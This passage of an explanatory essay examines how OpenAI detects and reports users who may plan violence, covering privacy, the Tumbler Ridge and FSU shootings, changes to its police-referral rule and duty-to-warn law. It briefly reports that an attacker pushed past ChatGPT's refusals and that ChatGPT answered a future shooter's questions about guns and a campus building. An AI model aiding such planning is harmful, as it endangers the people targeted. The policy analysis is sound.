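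Novelists are more likely to be caught by a system that reads whole conversations, because their research combines subjects much as a planner's does. They can explain why they are asking, and the results above suggest that this usually gets them more help. They also rarely need full technical detail, since a scene only has to convince readers. But "it's for a novel" is also the most obvious lie for a planner to tell. A limited answer works fairly well in both cases, because it gives a novelist enough for the scene while telling a planner little that is new.

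Journalists and researchers do need detail, but OpenAI has recently restricted it on one subject. Constantin reports that, under limits announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm past attacks caused, whatever the user's reason for asking and even if the facts are available elsewhere. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. The advantage of a rule that applies to everyone is that ChatGPT does not have to identify dangerous users and so cannot wrongly accuse anybody. But a criminologist gets the same restricted answer as someone who admires the killers. That may be justified for information that mostly appeals to would-be imitators, but it would not be for information about gun safety.

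The United States has about 19 million college students. If one in a thousand asked ChatGPT in a given year about a shooting on their own campus, that would be 19,000 students, and very few would be planning one. For those who are frightened, the type of response matters more than the amount of information. A kind question about what is worrying them would probably help. A ban would punish them for being afraid, and a police visit could make their fear much worse.

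Brown is right to worry most about that last response. She argues that useless reports would take police time away from more important work, and that some encounters between officers and innocent people could be fatal. OpenAI made a little over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), far fewer than the million people an unchecked detector would flag in the example above. But legal pressure could push the number of referrals up, as Brown expects.

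Brown also expects wary users to move to other chatbots, including foreign ones whose operators ignore requests from American police. OpenAI could no longer see the conversations of anyone planning violence who switched. Bans and police reports make switching more likely, but probably few people would leave because a chatbot asked whether they were all right.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Ikner asked ChatGPT about his looks, his faith and his wish to die, and many harmless users ask about the same things. OpenAI has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users who are dangerous. A system that looks for patterns over months needs to keep more of each user's history, or at least notes on it.

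OpenAI can answer that it already scans conversations, and that a language model must process every message to reply. If a warning sign leads only to a more careful answer, nobody else learns what the user wrote. The loss of privacy is much greater when an employee reads the chat, and greater still when the company passes it to the police. That is a reason to respond within the chat where that is enough, and to require better evidence before an employee reads it.

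Users may still hold back if they know that a program screens their messages. This matters most for suicidal people. If they believe that an honest message could lead to a ban or a police visit, some will stop writing about how they feel, and ChatGPT can't direct them to help. OpenAI could reduce this effect by making and keeping a promise that despair alone will never lead to a police report about violence.

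If OpenAI trained a system to find attackers using the chats of people like Ikner, it might treat loneliness, depression or an interest in fascism as evidence of a plan. Those traits are common among harmless people, and a government could later press the company to search for some of them for other purposes. The best protection is to give weight to what a user asks about carrying out an attack and very little to the user's politics or mental health. Judging by the published messages, this would probably have been enough to flag Ikner on the morning of the shooting, when his most alarming questions were about victims, guns and a building.

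Stored conversations are also subject to legal demands. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that in the first half of 2026 governments sent the company 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service of this size, and they are counts of requests rather than disclosures. But a system that kept notes on which users seemed dangerous would give investigators a new reason to request data.

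Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict, but acknowledges that child safety has often been a pretext for weakening privacy. For ChatGPT, some measures would serve both. Safety notes deleted after a few days would still have covered Ikner's whole morning before the shooting, and a more precise detector would expose fewer harmless people to human review.

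Outsiders cannot yet tell how precise OpenAI's detectors are. Bot Mutiny points out that the company's October announcement did not include how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had paused or banned. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo notes that the company has not said which figures the report will include. The most useful figures would be the number of users whose conversations OpenAI's staff read and the share of those users who turned out to be harmless.

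## When a company should tell the police

A police referral, in which OpenAI tells law enforcement about a user without waiting for a request, is the most serious step the company can take. It can bring in people who can visit a home, talk to a family or remove a gun, but it can also send armed officers to someone who was only writing a story. OpenAI and its critics disagree about when the company has a duty to make a referral to protect strangers a user might hurt.

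The February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a better test than the FSU attack of what OpenAI should do when it notices a possible threat. OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages eight months before the shooting and argued about whether to call the police. Nobody has shown that the company noticed Ikner before the FSU attack.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

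In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and the company banned the account.

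OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered a police referral as well as a ban, but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI also told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

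On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed five students and a teacher at the local school and then herself, according to the authorities. She had already killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. About two dozen other people were injured.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not catch her. The ban therefore did little to keep her off ChatGPT, and it closed the one account that employees had been reading with concern.

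Later reporting makes the decision in June 2025 harder to defend. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) describes dozens of chats in which she planned violence, or role-played or imagined mass shootings, and reports that she pushed past ChatGPT's refusals. Some of those chats may come from the second account, which the reviewers could not have seen at the time. Role play is also much weaker evidence than planning, so the number of chats of each kind matters.

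Victims and their families have sued OpenAI. According to ASIS International, a March 2026 complaint alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the attacker's "long-range planning". That wording is a little awkward for the plaintiffs, because OpenAI's test was whether violence was imminent. Seven more families sued in April. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September.

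The plaintiffs allege in the September complaints that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They allege that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Altman ratified the decision. They make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. He said the investigators report to him and that political and public relations concerns play no role.

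Both sides accept that OpenAI considered telling the police and did not. The dispute over who decided still matters, because misjudging a hard case is much easier to forgive than a decision made to protect the company's image.

In April 2026 Altman told the town's residents in a letter that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, according to Fortune (2026). O'Leary had already written that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. OpenAI evidently now thinks it should have alerted the police, but it has not conceded that its reviewers misapplied the rule they had at the time.

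It is hard to say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so they would have had good reason to take a warning about shooting scenarios seriously. But they already knew a great deal about her and had not been able to stop her. The best argument for a referral is that OpenAI and the police each had information the other lacked. OpenAI probably didn't know about the visits or the guns, and there is no public evidence that the police knew about the chats.

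### How the FSU case differs

| | Tumbler Ridge | FSU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag before the attack | Yes, in June 2025 | None publicly known |
| Staff who read the messages beforehand | About a dozen took part in the debate | None publicly known |
| What the user wrote | Scenarios of gun violence over several days | Mostly factual questions, some about a shooting at FSU |
| Time to act | Eight months | Roughly two and a half hours after the first question about a shooting at FSU |
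| The account | Banned, but the user had a second one | Open until the attack |

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI knew and did nothing. To make a similar claim, the FSU plaintiffs have to argue that OpenAI should have known, which means it also had a duty to look. Their case could be much stronger if OpenAI's records turned out to contain an alert about Ikner.

Van Rootselaar wrote openly about violence, but OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan, so a referral rule that required a target, means and time could miss that case. Ikner touched on a place, the guns and a time of day, but in his published messages he never said he would hurt anyone. A rule that required stated violence would probably miss him.

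Even if a reviewer had read Ikner's messages in time, OpenAI would still have had to find out who and where he was and reach the right police force before 11:57. A company can do that only if it has already arranged whom to call.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI described its practice in a post on 26 August 2025, four months after the FSU attack and two months after it banned Van Rootselaar. OpenAI wrote that if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, "we may refer it to ...". It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

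Some users were angry to learn that the company might report them at all. Futurism quotes a public defender, Stephen Hardwick, who wondered what this would mean for lawyers who use AI to sift evidence. Critics also noticed that Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist or lawyer.

OpenAI then loosened its criteria so that reviewers could refer someone to the police even if that person had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had worked on the change with mental-health, behavioural and policing experts "several months ago".

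| Period | What reviewers looked for | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI later described it | Credible and imminent planning | Refer the case |
| August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | It "may" refer the case |
| By February 2026 | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed a target, means and time | Refer the case |
| April 2026 | The same | "We notify law enforcement" |

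In the February letter, OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence. The promise about returning users addresses a specific failure at Tumbler Ridge. Reassessing the thresholds could affect far more people, because a small change can cause the systems to flag a very large number of harmless users.

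The April 2026 post adds that staff use structured criteria to assess the overall risk in cases that reviewers escalate. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot check how it would treat a particular conversation.

OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in every version, which is puzzling because it says it would now refer to the police the account it banned in June 2025, eight months before the attack. The company may be using the word loosely, to mean that violence could happen at any time, or giving it less weight than the published wording suggests. Either way, the wording is a poor guide for a user who wants to know what the company would report.

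One likely reason to keep the word is that privacy law makes exceptions for emergencies. The US Stored Communications Act, to the extent it covers chatbots, lets a provider voluntarily disclose a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. OpenAI (2025) uses a similar test in its policy on police requests for data. This exception is a poor fit for someone who seems dangerous but may not act for months.

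Ikner stated no plan, so the strict criteria, which required credible and imminent planning, would have given a cautious reviewer an easy reason to wait. The looser criteria would have made it easier to refer him to the police by the end of his last morning using ChatGPT.

### The staff dispute and the number of referrals

Tumbler Ridge was part of a wider disagreement inside OpenAI. According to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, employees argued at a meeting that the company should alert the authorities more often, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. At the time, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year.

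Both positions are reasonable. Staff who regularly read threats see how bad the worst ones are and know that banning a user may not stop that person. But they may also come to see danger too readily, and the lawyers were right that the company has obligations to users as well as to potential victims. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for doing too little about conversations that people did review.

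Fifteen to thirty cases a year is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of users have asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI suspended their accounts. If the old rate of referrals still applied during that time, the company can have reported only a small share of them. Many of these users may have been curious or testing the model.

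OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, an annual rate of over 800, or about 27 times the top of the earlier range. Looser criteria are an obvious explanation, but better scanning, more reviewers and more users could all have contributed. The two figures may also count different things.

As Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison when it announced the 200 referrals. It also did not say which countries' police received them, how many concerned a specific victim, or how many led to an arrest. It claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

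The other report concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

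Those dates put the arrest at about 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter and cannot be one of the 200. It may still have protected a child. But an arrest does not prove there was a plot, and the two news reports contain almost no information about the other cases. The public would need to know how many referrals the police considered useful and how many led them to someone harmless.

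OpenAI now contacts the police about danger much more often than the police contact OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. The company received ten in the previous half-year and disclosed data in only one case. That low rate suggests it applies its emergency test strictly when governments ask for data, though some requests may have been faulty or may have concerned accounts it could not find.

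### The duty to warn

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. That starting point favours OpenAI, which denies in the FSU litigation that it had a duty to warn, Law360 reports.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers picked him up, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

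The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect the patient's intended victim. The duty applies if the therapist determines that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then take reasonable care, which could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the case. Poddar's psychologist had told the police about him, which OpenAI did not do before Van Rootselaar's attack, but the court still let the family's claim against the therapists go ahead.

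California's Supreme Court later limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A threat to a whole campus raises the same difficulty. Other states have gone further. In 2016 Washington State's Supreme Court extended a psychiatrist's duty to foreseeable victims whom the patient had never named.

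Florida's courts have been less receptive to a duty to warn. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), an appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable after a patient shot and killed a man. The court reasoned that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence and that such a duty would damage patients' trust.

The Florida legislature later imposed a narrower duty. Since 2019, psychiatrists and other therapists there have had to tell the police if a patient makes a specific threat to kill or seriously injure an identified or readily available person. The duty applies only if the therapist judges that the patient has the apparent intent and ability to carry out the threat imminently.

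Ikner made no specific threat in the published messages, so this law probably would not have required a Florida therapist who heard the same things that morning to report him. A good therapist would, however, have asked many more questions and acted on his suicidal thoughts. It would be odd for a chatbot company to have a stricter duty to report than a psychiatrist has.

The FSU plaintiffs have a better argument than one based on *Tarasoff*. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a person whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to take care. The therapists in cases like *Tarasoff* were only accused of failing to stop someone, whereas ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about guns and the student union. If a court accepts that those answers added to the danger, the plaintiffs may not need to prove a special relationship. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who are suing in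 California, rely more on what OpenAI failed to do after its staff read the messages.

### Extending the duty to chatbot companies

One argument for extending the duty is that people confide in ChatGPT as they might in a therapist, and some of them tell nobody else. If OpenAI's staff have read a credible threat, calling the police is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

Altman's comparison supports this argument. In a September 2025 OpenAI post, he argued that conversations with AI should be as protected as those with doctors and lawyers, with exceptions for serious misuse. But in many states, therapists have for decades had duties to third parties as well as to their patients. A company that asks for similar confidentiality has a weak argument for refusing all such duties.

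The main argument against having OpenAI tell the police is that it knows its users less well than a therapist knows a patient. A therapist has training, meets the patient repeatedly and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be joking, writing fiction or testing the system, and they may not know the person's real name. Courts have doubted that even psychiatrists can predict violence.

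This problem is worse at OpenAI's scale. A therapist might have to consider issuing a warning a few times in a career, whereas OpenAI would have to do so a great many times a day. Making the company liable for missed attacks but not for mistaken reports would also encourage the over-reporting that Brown expects.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could apply only if a trained reviewer had concluded that a user posed a serious risk to other people. That would cover Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs are right about what the investigators concluded, but not FSU, on the public evidence. As with Askins's argument about negligent undertaking, a company could escape the duty by reviewing less, so lawmakers would also have to require a reasonable review process. Even so, the narrower duty seems fairer than a duty to report whatever a perfect reader would have noticed.

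### Reporting laws

US federal law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Comparing that figure with the 200 referrals a quarter for violence gives some idea of how a legal requirement can affect the number of reports. However, an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas judging a worrying conversation means predicting what a person will do.

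Congress has considered a similar duty for violence. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, would have required online services to report to the Justice Department messages connected with serious crimes. Companies that failed to report them could have lost their Section 230 protection. Neither version passed. The bill covered private messages as well as public posts, so it would have encouraged companies to report a great deal of ordinary speech.

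State laws on chatbots have focused on suicide. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots and a similar one in New York require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. Neither law requires operators to call the police about a threat to others. Florida's proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes could push companies to report more, but they would not penalize a failure to report.

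OpenAI's promises to Canadian ministers after Tumbler Ridge have no legal force of their own. Canada's federal privacy law allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. An earlier online-harms bill, C-63, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It was about social media, so it would not have settled when a chatbot company must report a user.

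The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. It requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge exposed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He added that the only people looking at the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". That is a strong argument for outside inspection but a weaker one for a reporting requirement, because an inspector could check whether OpenAI makes sensible decisions without forcing it to make more referrals. An inspector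 could also find out how often OpenAI is wrong, which neither a lawsuit nor a reporting quota would reveal.

### How other companies decide

Other AI companies also allow themselves to report users. Google's policy on government requests allows the company to provide information to prevent death or serious physical harm, and gives school shootings and bomb threats as examples. Meta says it works with law enforcement when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is necessary to protect someone's health or safety.

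These policies state that a company may go to the police, but not what would make it do so. OpenAI has published more about its process, partly because it had to after Tumbler Ridge. Without a shared standard, the same conversation could lead to a police referral at one company and only a ban at another. A banned user can also move to a competitor, which would not know about the ban unless the companies shared information, and sharing it would create a privacy problem.

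### What happens after a report

A referral is useful only if the police can act on it. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office, and about six weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. If chatbot companies sent the police thousands of weak reports, the police would be more likely to miss a credible one.

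Brown has some reason to fear that some police visits could end in a death. About one in five of the people American officers have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's count. Most visits end without violence, but an officer who expects a potential mass shooter will arrive more prepared to use force.

For fairness, a referral should also include enough of both sides of the conversation for someone else to judge it. In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether a violent message was part of a story the chatbot had helped to develop, or whether the chatbot had encouraged it.

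Research on therapy gives some support to the worry that users would stop confiding in ChatGPT. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn of violent patients were associated with about 5% more homicides. He suggested that patients may say less, or that therapists may avoid treating dangerous people. This single study of a few legal changes doesn't establish that a reporting law for chatbots would lead to more deaths, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.

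OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police probably reduced this effect for suicidal users, but it does not settle how to handle people who, like Ikner, write about both suicide and violence.

The company can sometimes alert someone other than the police. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. For an adult, the company could alert a relative or friend, who can ask questions that an officer could not and may control access to guns. In the Tallahassee case, Ikner's guns belonged to his stepmother, and a warning that reached her in time might have led her to lock them up. Since the Parkland shooting, Florida has let police ask a court to take guns away from a dangerous person, but an order against Ikner might not have covered guns that belonged to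 her.
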